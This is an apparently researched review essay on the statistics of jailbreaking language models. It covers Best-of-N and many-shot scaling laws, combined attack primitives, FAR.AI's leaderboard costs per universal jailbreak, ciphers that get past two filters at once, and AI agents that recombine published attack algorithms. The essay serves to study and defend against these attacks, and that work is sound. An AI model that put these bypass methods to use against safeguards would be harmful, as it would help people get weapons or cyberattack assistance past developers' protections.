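Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, dealt with this in a method called SABER. They assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution and find the *α* and *β* that best explain how many attempts succeeded on each request. A request with no successes then counts as evidence that *p* is small, without forcing it to zero. They take the failure rate measured after *n* attempts and extend it to *N*:

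failure after *N* = failure after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

They tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, had an average error of 12.04 points.

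The results also show that comparing attacks on a single attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes were at first less successful than an attack from a specially trained model. By 15 attempts they had overtaken it, and by 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model's attack, according to one of the judges. Their failure rate fell faster, which corresponds to a larger *α* in the formula.

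An automated judge's mistakes also accumulate over many attempts. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one harmless answer over 1,000 failed attempts. Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers themselves, but Feng and colleagues relied on the automated judges. Feng and colleagues' forecasts are good predictions of how often those judges would flag an answer, which may be higher than the true rate of harmful answers.

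### Is it really a power law?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that *p* is close to *log-normal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so failures would fall faster and faster as attempts accumulate. The exponent would grow roughly in proportion to log *N* instead of staying fixed.

Biroli reaches this through an analogy with physics. A basic barrier protects each request, and each random alteration adds another barrier of random height. The model then gets over the total barrier by chance, as a particle jostled by heat does. Five numbers describe a given language model under a given kind of alteration: the average height of the basic barriers, how easily alterations get through, how much each of these varies between requests, and how the two are related.

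The experiments used five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On the two main models, both Qwen, Biroli used 400 requests from AdvBench, another standard set, randomly altering each request 100 times and collecting 300 answers to each version. A separate run used 10,000 alterations with one answer each. Most of the alterations added noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which a user of a hosted chatbot can't do. Results from a smaller test that altered the text itself fitted the same kind of law.

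Biroli fitted the law to at most 100 alterations and predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta law's were off by about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. On the smaller Qwen model, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 alterations, so the choice between them hardly matters for short-range forecasts. It matters more when an attacker can make many attempts, because Biroli's law predicts more success than a fixed power law does.

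Researchers also disagree about what happens after very many attempts. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that the failures can switch from a power law to an exponential fall when the attacker adds text designed to weaken the model's refusals. They suggest that such text keeps *p* above some minimum greater than zero, even for the best-protected requests. If so, the failures must eventually fall exponentially.

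Biroli gives a more ordinary explanation for the switch. A test set contains a limited number of requests, so after enough attempts only the hardest one is left, and the average then follows that request's exponential curve. The two-part example above behaves the same way after about 1,000 attempts, when nearly all the unbroken requests belong to the harder half. Biroli checked this explanation by drawing random subsets of the requests. The switch came earlier in smaller subsets, as expected if the size of the test set causes it.

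This is convincing for Biroli's data but not conclusive for Halder and colleagues' results. Biroli tested random alterations and says the theory doesn't cover attacks that improve their text step by step, such as one that Halder and colleagues used. A strong attack could raise the minimum value of *p* while a small test set also bends the curve. Separating the two effects would require much larger sets of requests.

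Biroli's work is also limited because the models are small, nearly all the requests come from one English-language dataset, and the results depend heavily on the judge. On the same answers from the smaller Qwen model, the main judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and a stricter one flagged only 0.3%. People who reviewed a sample without knowing the verdicts agreed with 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. The log-normal law still predicted better than the Beta law with the stricter judge, which supports the shape of the curve, but the absolute success rates are much less trustworthy.

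### A power law with a different cause

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found another power law in a very different attack. The attacker writes one long prompt with many invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256.

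If *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, the researchers' formula is

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*,

where E is an average over requests, and *C*, *α* and *K* are fitted constants. It resembles the Best-of-N formula, but it describes something else. In Best-of-N, *p* stays the same and the attacker draws more tickets. In many-shot jailbreaking there is only one ticket, and each added example makes it more likely to win.

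The cause seems to be *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia. Larger models learned faster from the examples and were often easier to attack this way. This is a problem for defenders because in-context learning also helps make language models useful.

The curve is a power law, so it is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Safety training raised the line's starting point, so the attacker needed more examples, but it hardly changed the slope. Training on the attack itself gave the same result. In both cases, the attack would still work with enough examples.

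Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of them many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also tested removing the markers that show the model who is speaking. The training flattened the slope, often completely, and the two measures worked best together. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

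Their test used only one model and at most 48 examples per prompt, so it can't show that the line stays flat in prompts many times longer. But it contradicts the idea that defences can only delay this attack. Anil and colleagues had themselves found a simple measure that did much more than delay it. Adding warnings before and after the user's text cut the ASR from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 examples, though they hadn't checked how this affected the model's usefulness.

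### More attempts at better odds

The two attacks combine well because one raises *p* and the other makes many attempts. Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot prompt before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Combined with random changes, it reached an ASR of 74% in 274 attempts, whereas random changes alone needed about 6,000, roughly 22 times as many.

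For other models, the researchers used opening texts that a second language model had written and refined. These raised the final ASR from 86% to 97% for text sent to GPT-4o, from 32% to 70% for images sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 59% to 87% for audio sent to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Later studies combine primitives much more systematically, but even these simple pairs show that a technique with a low ASR on its own can save an attacker thousands of attempts.

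### Must the chance stay above zero?

For most of the requests tested on each of these models, at least one attempt succeeded, so the chance of success per attempt was above zero. The data doesn't establish that the curve would keep rising until every request succeeded, though Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack "may eventually jailbreak any target request".

Nobody knows whether the remaining requests can be broken at all. If 10,000 attempts all fail, *p* is probably below 0.0003, but it could be 0.0001 or a billion times smaller. The fitted curves can't settle this, because both the Beta and the log-normal distributions assume that every request has some chance of success. If 5% of requests were unbreakable, the true curve would level off at 95%, but over the range researchers have tested, it could look much like one that keeps rising. A few curves in the Best-of-N study did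 flatten, but the researchers attributed this to answers they had reclassified as harmless after the program had stopped trying.

A model that picks its words at random gives almost any text some probability, so *p* may never be exactly zero. This matters little in practice, because no attacker would ever notice the difference between zero and one chance in 10²⁰.

The curve describes one model, with one set of defences, under one kind of alteration, so it doesn't show that *p* must stay at its current value. In Biroli's figures, a typical attempt on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded about half the time before the training that turned it into a chat model, and about 1% of the time afterwards, with the same amount of noise. A basic limit on robustness might still stop *p* from falling much further, but repeated attempts can't reveal such a limit because they only measure how good the present defences are.

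An average over 159 requests can also hide how well a model resists a particular request. An attacker usually wants one specific answer, and the *p* for that request determines how many attempts it is likely to take. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on the others too. A developer's model could have a high overall ASR and still protect the few most dangerous subjects well, or the reverse.

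### What would raise the attacker's bill?

An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed with a single request, so cutting *p* to a tenth multiplies that number by ten. If a defence does this for every request, the whole curve moves to the right. In the two-part example, the ASR after 10,000 attempts would drop from 82% to 55%, and the attacker would need 100,000 attempts to get back to 82%. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, the cost of reaching 82% would rise from $10 to $100 per request, which would stop few serious attackers.

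Such a defence leaves the slope of the power law unchanged. A defence changes the slope only if it works better against some requests than others, and so alters the share of very hard ones. One of the Best-of-N researchers said in the online discussion of their paper that circuit breaking had changed the slope a little, and that they expected filters on a model's input and output to change it considerably.

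Rate limits slow an attacker down but don't change *p*. If each account is limited to 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days with one account and one day with 100 accounts. How much a rate limit slows an attacker therefore depends on how well the provider controls who can open an account.

Account bans can do more, because they make failed attempts expensive. Suppose that *p* = 0.0001, the provider bans an account after 20 suspicious requests, and a new account costs the attacker $2. Each account then has about a 0.2% chance of success, so the attacker should expect to use about 500 accounts. Those cost $1,000, compared with $10 in fees for the attempts. If the developer also cuts *p* to a tenth, the attacker needs about 5,000 accounts, which cost $10,000. Together, the two measures raise the cost about a thousandfold, though neither makes the model robust in the strict sense.

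Best-of-N is easy to punish in this way because it produces a long run of nearly identical harmful requests, most of which the model refuses. The many-shot attack is harder to notice because it needs only one long prompt, so a provider has to recognise that prompt when it arrives. If a company publishes its model's weights, an attacker can run the model on their own computer, where the company can't ban them or limit their attempts, so the only protection left is a low *p*.

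## Do weak attacks become strong when combined?

Hughes and colleagues combined a many-shot prompt with random changes and showed that two techniques can work better together. Such combinations are hard for developers to defend against because there are so many. If an attacker can use or leave out each of 30 techniques, there are 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion. A developer can include examples of all 30 techniques in a model's safety training, but only a tiny share of the combinations.

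### The parts of an attack

Timm and colleagues sort their 67 primitives by what each contributes to an attack. The 23 *core strategies*, such as role play, carry the harmful request and can be used as attacks on their own. The 21 *augmentations* support a core strategy without containing the request, for instance by claiming false authority. The 17 *transformations* change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. The six *follow-ups* are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer, such as a request for more detail.

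Each attack in their test has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If all the parts fitted together, that would allow

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

combinations, where 18 stands for the 17 transformations or none, and 7 for the six follow-ups or none. Many parts don't fit together, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million valid *variants*, their word for a fully specified attack.

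Having 100 million variants helps an attacker only if some combinations work much better than their parts and the attacker can find them with little effort. All the variants would fail against a model that always detected the underlying harmful request.

### Attacks as programs

Wei and colleagues observed in 2023 that simple attacks could be more successful when combined. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a programming language for writing such combinations. Each primitive is a small function that alters a text, and an attack is a program that runs several of these functions in turn. A language model wrote new programs based on earlier ones. The researchers tested each program on five harmful requests and used the more successful ones as examples for the next round.

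The search produced 15,891 new attacks on six models, and 2,656 of them (17%) had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. These estimates are rough because each is based on only five requests, so 40% means two successes. An attack that really works one time in five will get two or more successes about 26% of the time. The automated judge also agreed with human labels on only 78% of the labelled answers. Even so, several attacks had success rates above 90% on models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were then among the best available.

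The best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on the others. The search also did much worse when the researchers gave it two general-purpose primitives instead of the specific ones people had designed. It seems to have been better at combining known tricks than at finding new ones.

### Most pairs don't help

A search for successful combinations can't show how well a typical combination works. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead tried every pairing of two different techniques from a set of twelve, in both orders, for a total of 132 ordered pairs. For each pair, a language model rewrote 520 harmful requests using the first technique, then rewrote the results using the second. The targets were three older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek chat model.

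Most of the techniques were weak on their own. Their average attack success rate (ASR), with one attempt per request, was 7% on GPT-4, 12% on DeepSeek and 15% on GPT-3.5. Setting the request in a fictional story was the exception, with an ASR between 47% and 70%.

Bugnot and colleagues counted a pair as successful only if both techniques were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair did better than either technique alone. Between 5% and 14% of pairs met this standard, depending on the model, and none met it consistently on all three models.

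The true share could be higher, because the researchers left out every pair whose two techniques survived together less often than in the median pair. This cutoff removes about half the pairs regardless of the models. Roughly 10% to 28% of the remaining pairs were successful.

Some pairs failed because one step undid the other. When the first step scrambled the characters, the second usually couldn't build on it, and paraphrasing an encrypted request didn't preserve both changes. In other pairs, both techniques remained intact but rarely worked. Combining an instruction to ignore the model's instructions with a disguise such as translation or encryption left both techniques intact in about 338 of the 520 prompts on average, but the ASR on those prompts was 0.76%.

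A few pairs of attacks did work better in combination. Adding invented examples of compliance after a misleading argument or a translation made the attack more effective against DeepSeek and GPT-3.5, but not against GPT-4.

Order also mattered, at least in the examples Bugnot and colleagues describe, though they don't count how often reversing a pair changed the result overall. Weak techniques did better when the story came second, but in either order the pair generally did worse than the story alone. The apparent reinforcement came mostly from the story, which the other technique slightly weakened.

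These results apply to an attacker who combines two techniques without checking the outcome. A more careful attacker would discard the garbled prompts and keep the few pairs that work, which wouldn't take long with only 132 pairs to try.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested larger combinations on leading models in June and July 2026 for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard. They drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer built another 500, also spread evenly over the strategies, and chose the other parts based on what tends to work in practice.

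The variants were tested on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals are requests for technical details that have little legitimate use but don't mention a harmful purpose, while the other half make the purpose explicit. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on 75% of a domain's goals, so an attack that worked on only one of these halves couldn't qualify.

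Trying every variant on every goal would have taken 2.16 million attempts for four models, so the researchers used a filter with three stages. They judged each variant separately for each model and domain:

1. The variant had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new goals.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 goals.

The first stage took 240,000 attempts. It should have screened out few effective attacks, because a variant that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing.

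| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average spending per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These counts include any variant that was universal in at least one domain. Among the expert's variants, 77% of those tried on Grok 4.5 and 46% of those tried on Gemini 3.1 Pro met this criterion. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test.

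The cause is easier to see in the differences between domains than in the totals. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Biology was also the only domain where both weaker models had strong filters in front of them. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked 97% to 100% of the biology requests before Gemini produced any text, and almost none in the other four domains. The filters on Grok 4.5 blocked 81% to 83% of the biology requests, 39% of the chemical ones and hardly any of the rest.

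The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 fits the same pattern. The expert's universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to none, while those in the other four domains stayed about the same or increased. This is good evidence that robustness depends on effort, because the company and the attacks stayed the same, and much of the comparison is within a single model. A basic limit on robustness would affect biology as well as explosives.

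Blocking requests before the model answers isn't the only defence that worked, however. OpenAI's system blocked at most 3% of the plain chemical requests before GPT-5.6 Sol produced any text, yet no variant was universal against that system.

### What would the first jailbreak cost?

The $58 and $278 are averages, the amount the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost of finding the first, which is roughly

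price per attempt × variants tried before success × attempts per variant.

The imagined attacker tries each variant on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining variants on 103 requests in total, enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. If 5% of variants pass the first test, the average variant takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 ≈ 13 attempts instead of 103. The estimate rises if the successful variants are near-copies of one another, because there are then fewer separate weaknesses to find.

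| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

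Without the quick check, the chemical figures would be $719 for Grok and about $3,300 for Gemini. The figures are all for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking of domains by cost. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in cyber at $24, making it the model's cheapest domain by average spending. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. Many near-identical successes could produce this difference. The launch statement also overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain. The technical report counts jailbreaks that work in any one domain, and it lists none in biology.

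The $14,200 is a statistical minimum. If none of 1,000 random variants works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, and the researchers converted that limit into dollars. Testing more variants without a success would have raised the minimum. So $14,200 mostly reflects how far they searched, and we can't use it to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

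### What an expert adds

To see what the expert red-teamer's skill contributed, Timm and colleagues compared success rates on the two weaker models across the ten combinations of model and domain. Ranking the combinations by the random variants' success gave almost the same order as ranking them by the expert's, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The expert made attacks on the same weak points more reliable but didn't uncover different ones.

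Much of the expert's skill lay in leaving out primitives that didn't help. The researchers measured each primitive's *lift*, the success rate of random variants that included it minus the success rate of those that didn't. The primitives the expert used most often all had positive lift. The random variants also included primitives with almost no lift, or with negative lift, which made an attack less likely to work. This agrees with Bugnot and colleagues' finding that adding a technique often has no effect or makes an attack weaker, and it explains how most combinations can be poor while a skilled person's combinations usually succeed.

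Because the correlation is high, developers can use low-effort random testing to find where a model needs work, though it greatly understates how easily an expert could break the model there. But the correlation is partly due to both sets of variants using the same 67 primitives. An expert with a new technique might find weak points elsewhere.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discoverable version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose attacks that existing defences can stop, and says at least some developers already use those defences in their products. It attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

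Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. The primitives come mostly from published research, public code and online forums, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained their models and filters on the same mechanisms. The test also used only static attacks, which Timm and colleagues say tend to stop improving against the most robust models. Two models with no universal jailbreaks in this test could therefore differ widely in how long they resist a persistent attacker.

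In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% and 5.7% for two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon respectively. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon, though real requests vary in difficulty. These figures measure single successes, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of attacks that work across a whole domain.

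Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on 1 December, which includes a test of whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. The index tests hosted models through their developers' own services, but runs models with published weights locally, without safety filters. Running them this way is realistic because an attacker could do it too, but it means the index compares whole systems with bare models.

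### Why two filters can fail together

Combining attacks is especially useful against a layered defence, because each attack can target a different layer. For example, a transformation may hide the request from a filter while an augmentation makes the model less likely to refuse it.

The usual argument for having several layers is that their miss rates multiply. If an input filter and an output filter each miss 5% of attacks, and their errors are independent, both miss

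0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25% of attacks. In general, though,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last term is 5% only if attacks that fool the first filter are no more likely than others to fool the second. If each filter misses a share *q* of attacks and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both miss *q*² + *ρ* × *q* × (1 − *q*). For *q* = 5%, this gives:

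| Correlation between errors | Attacks that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.73%, or 1 in 138 |
| 0.5 | 2.6%, or 1 in 38 |
| 1 | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 lets through nearly three times as many attacks as independence would.

A single trick that defeats both filters can make their errors highly correlated. Suppose 4% of attacks use a cipher that neither filter can read, and on all other attacks the filters err independently, each about 1% of the time. Each filter misses about 5% of attacks overall, and about 4% get past both. The second filter therefore stops only about a fifth of the attacks that get past the first, whereas it would stop 95% of them if the filters' errors were fully independent.

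The filters do worse once attackers learn which trick works. The 4% is an average over a mixture of past attacks, but an attacker who knows about the cipher can use it every time, and both filters will miss every attempt. Average miss rates, even multiplied together, are therefore of little use in predicting how well filters will stop an attacker who adapts.

This kind of trick is common in practice. Of the 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 19 use ciphers that disguise both the question and the answer. Most of the 28 came from red-teamers working against deployed safeguards, who had good reason to look for a technique that gets past two filters at once.

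The best second layer therefore fails for different reasons than the first. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can read common encodings, along with monitors that follow the model's reasoning or its internal activity. A model has to work out what an encoded question means to answer it, so a monitor may be able to detect that meaning inside the model even when the input and output are unreadable. How much the monitor adds depends on how often it catches attacks that the text filters miss, which its average miss rate doesn't measure.

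### Are the answers any good?

Stacking techniques can also make an attack less effective. Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation per variant because chains of them tend to produce prompts that the model can't understand. A long, elaborate prompt also contains more unusual text for a filter to detect. If the model does comply, decoding a cipher while following several layers of instructions may make its answer worse. Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of quality the *jailbreak tax* in 2025. If this loss were large, many successful jailbreaks would produce useless answers.

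*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* challenges this for stronger models. In the paper, Anthropic researchers applied the 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, and compared the scores with those for the plain questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model overall, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The strongest automated attack they tested got past Anthropic's deployed filters on nearly all test questions and left the models' abilities almost intact.

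Weaker models' scores fell more, largely because they couldn't decode the ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a cipher lowered the scores of every model above Haiku by less than 10% on average. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to lower scores more (a correlation of 0.69). Combining jailbreaks therefore does make answers worse, but the effect shrinks as models improve, so attackers can use more elaborate combinations against a better model for the same loss in quality.

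The tax remains for some kinds of task. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary test where the model had to act as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. Multiple-choice questions are also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the result. The tax is probably close to zero for an attacker who wants a fact from a strong model, but it may still be large for one who needs a long chain of correct steps.

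In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues' graders checked whether an answer was detailed, relevant and compliant, but not whether it was correct, so some of the universal jailbreaks counted against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have produced confident instructions that wouldn't work. The researchers think this is unlikely to change the ranking of the models, because the models were so far apart, and advise developers not to rely on bad answers as a safeguard.

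## Are new attacks new, and will the supply run out?

The list of known jailbreaks could be growing because models have an endless supply of unrelated weaknesses, or because attackers are recombining a limited set of ideas. FAR.AI's researchers, for example, produced more than 100 million variants from 67 primitives. A limited set would be far better for defenders. Developers could train a model to resist a few hundred ideas, and that would be enough if the model then also resisted new combinations of them.

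### A dictionary of jailbreaks

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether new jailbreaks are mostly old ones recombined. They collected 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline broke each attack into *skills*, such as presenting a request as academic work, and produced a list of 16,901 skills.

The researchers then compressed this list with *sparse dictionary learning*. The method represents each skill as a list of numbers *x* and looks for a much smaller set of entries *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₖ from which it can roughly rebuild every skill:

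*x* ≈ *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where most of the weights *w* are zero. The finished dictionary had about 397 entries, each with a description written by a language model.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* tested whether old skills explain new attacks by building the dictionary from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and using it to rebuild the skills in later ones. Rebuilding an unseen skill took five to seven entries on average. The entries explained unseen skills better as the dictionary drew on more attacks, until the explanation score levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. Dabas and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks are becoming less novel.

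The rebuilding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are about 5 trillion ways to choose six entries from 397, even before setting the weights, and that many combinations can describe a great many things. The later skills probably weren't simple copies, since an old skill under a new name should need only one or two entries. A good control would be to rebuild some skills that experts consider original and see whether the score drops.

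The levelling-off is ambiguous too. If attackers were running out of ideas, the score should keep approaching its maximum. A score that stays at 4.3 could mean that each new batch of attacks contains about the same small amount that older attacks can't explain. The later attacks also span only about three months and all come from researchers who read one another's papers.

A more basic problem is that the dictionary compares descriptions of attacks, which may not show why the attacks work. Two attacks may both pose as academic work, but one might succeed because it claims authority and the other because its formal style hides what the user wants. Attacks with very different descriptions might also exploit the same weakness. Researchers could test whether old and new attacks share a weakness by training a model to resist the old skills and checking whether the later attacks stop working.

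Dabas and colleagues did this as well. They combined entries from the dictionary to rewrite harmful requests, and trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, on the results. Both models became more robust to attacks they hadn't seen, including attacks spread over several turns, and they still rarely refused harmless requests. The researchers' open model resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini did. Covering more skills mattered, and more data alone wasn't enough. Training on larger combinations also helped against more complex attacks.

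These training results are much better evidence of shared mechanisms than the rebuilding scores, because training on old skills changed how the models handled other attacks. But nobody had designed those attacks to defeat this training. Most of the image defences that Carlini, Tramèr and others broke had also done well against existing attacks. A harder test would use an attacker who has read the dictionary and looks for attacks it doesn't cover.

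### Learning a family from one example

If jailbreaks come in families, seeing one member should help a defender block the rest. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six attack strategies, giving the defender one successful example of each. They then had a language model try 1,000 times per strategy to imitate the example with other harmful requests, and trained an input filter on the imitations and harmless messages.

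The filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) on new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three chat models. It cut the ASR on unseen variants, such as the same trick in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. Using the imitations lowered the average ASR over both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

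One example could not have done this if each strategy exploited many unrelated flaws. But the protection was much weaker against slightly changed attacks, even though the researchers did not design those changes to beat the filter. Peng and colleagues leave it to future research to test the defence against attackers who know how it works.

A persistent attacker can also still succeed after a fifteenfold reduction. If the success rate per attempt falls from 30% to 2%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. And the developer can't apply the method until it notices a successful jailbreak, so the method is of little use where a single harmful answer does serious damage.

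### AI agents that recombine attacks

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI coding agents try to invent new attacks. They gave the agents 33 published algorithms for attacking a model whose weights the attacker has. The agents repeatedly proposed a new algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next one. Against an open safety filter from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published one.

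Most of the progress came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. The agents depended heavily on the published work. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with one algorithm instead of 33, its lowest error on the researchers' test task rose from 0.12 to 2.12, even though it could still search the internet. The two best agents, which used models from different companies, independently arrived at the same main idea.

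The experiment may have encouraged recombination, since anyone given 33 algorithms and asked to beat them is likely to start by mixing them. The researchers also point out that an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a person can explore a half-formed one. They regard the results as a lower limit on what such agents can do, and stronger models have since come out.

The agents were inventing ways to search for inputs that defeat a model, so their lack of originality is weak evidence about how many different weaknesses a model has. But their results show that recombining existing ideas can be enough for a successful attack. An algorithm that one agent developed on unrelated models later succeeded in all 50 tests against a model trained to resist instructions hidden in its input, while the best published algorithm, after careful tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. A limited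 set of ideas therefore helps defenders only if their models learn to handle combinations of them.

### Estimating what nobody has found

None of these studies estimates how many mechanisms are still undiscovered. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species their traps have missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple method for such problems. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

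Suppose red-teamers sort 200 successful jailbreaks by mechanism, and 30 of them each use a mechanism that none of the others use. The chance that the next successful jailbreak uses an unseen mechanism is then about 30/200, or 15%.

To see why this works, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a success uses mechanism *i*. The chance that this mechanism is missing from the first *n* successes and then turns up in the next one is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. Adding this up over all mechanisms gives the chance that the next success uses a new one:

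Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*.

The expected number of mechanisms that appear exactly once is Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). Dividing by *n* gives the expected share of one-offs:

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1).

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare mechanisms. So the estimate doesn't require knowing the probabilities or how many mechanisms exist. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing to estimate the chance that the next automatically generated test will reveal something new.

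With only 200 successes, however, the 15% could be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error is no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*).

For *N* = 200 and *γ* = 0.05, this is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee is only that the true chance is below about 51%. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points would take more than 10,000 recorded successes. Typical errors are smaller, since the guarantee must hold for every possible set of probabilities.

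The estimate also depends on what counts as one mechanism. Treating every cipher as a separate mechanism might raise the 30 one-offs to 80 and the estimate to 40%, while lumping all disguises together might lower them to 10 and 5%. One experiment in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a language model to group failures by the remedy they need. This rule suits defenders, who mainly want to know how many more fixes they will have to make. The paper also develops upper limits on the chance of an unseen failure that stay valid no matter when the testers decide to stop.

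### What a thousand failures rule out

Testers who find nothing can still calculate a limit, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes for programs that pass every test. If each random draw finds a working attack with probability *p*, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which *n* draws would have only a 5% chance of all failing:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

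Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives FAR.AI's limit of about 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, after 1,000 failed attempts on each.

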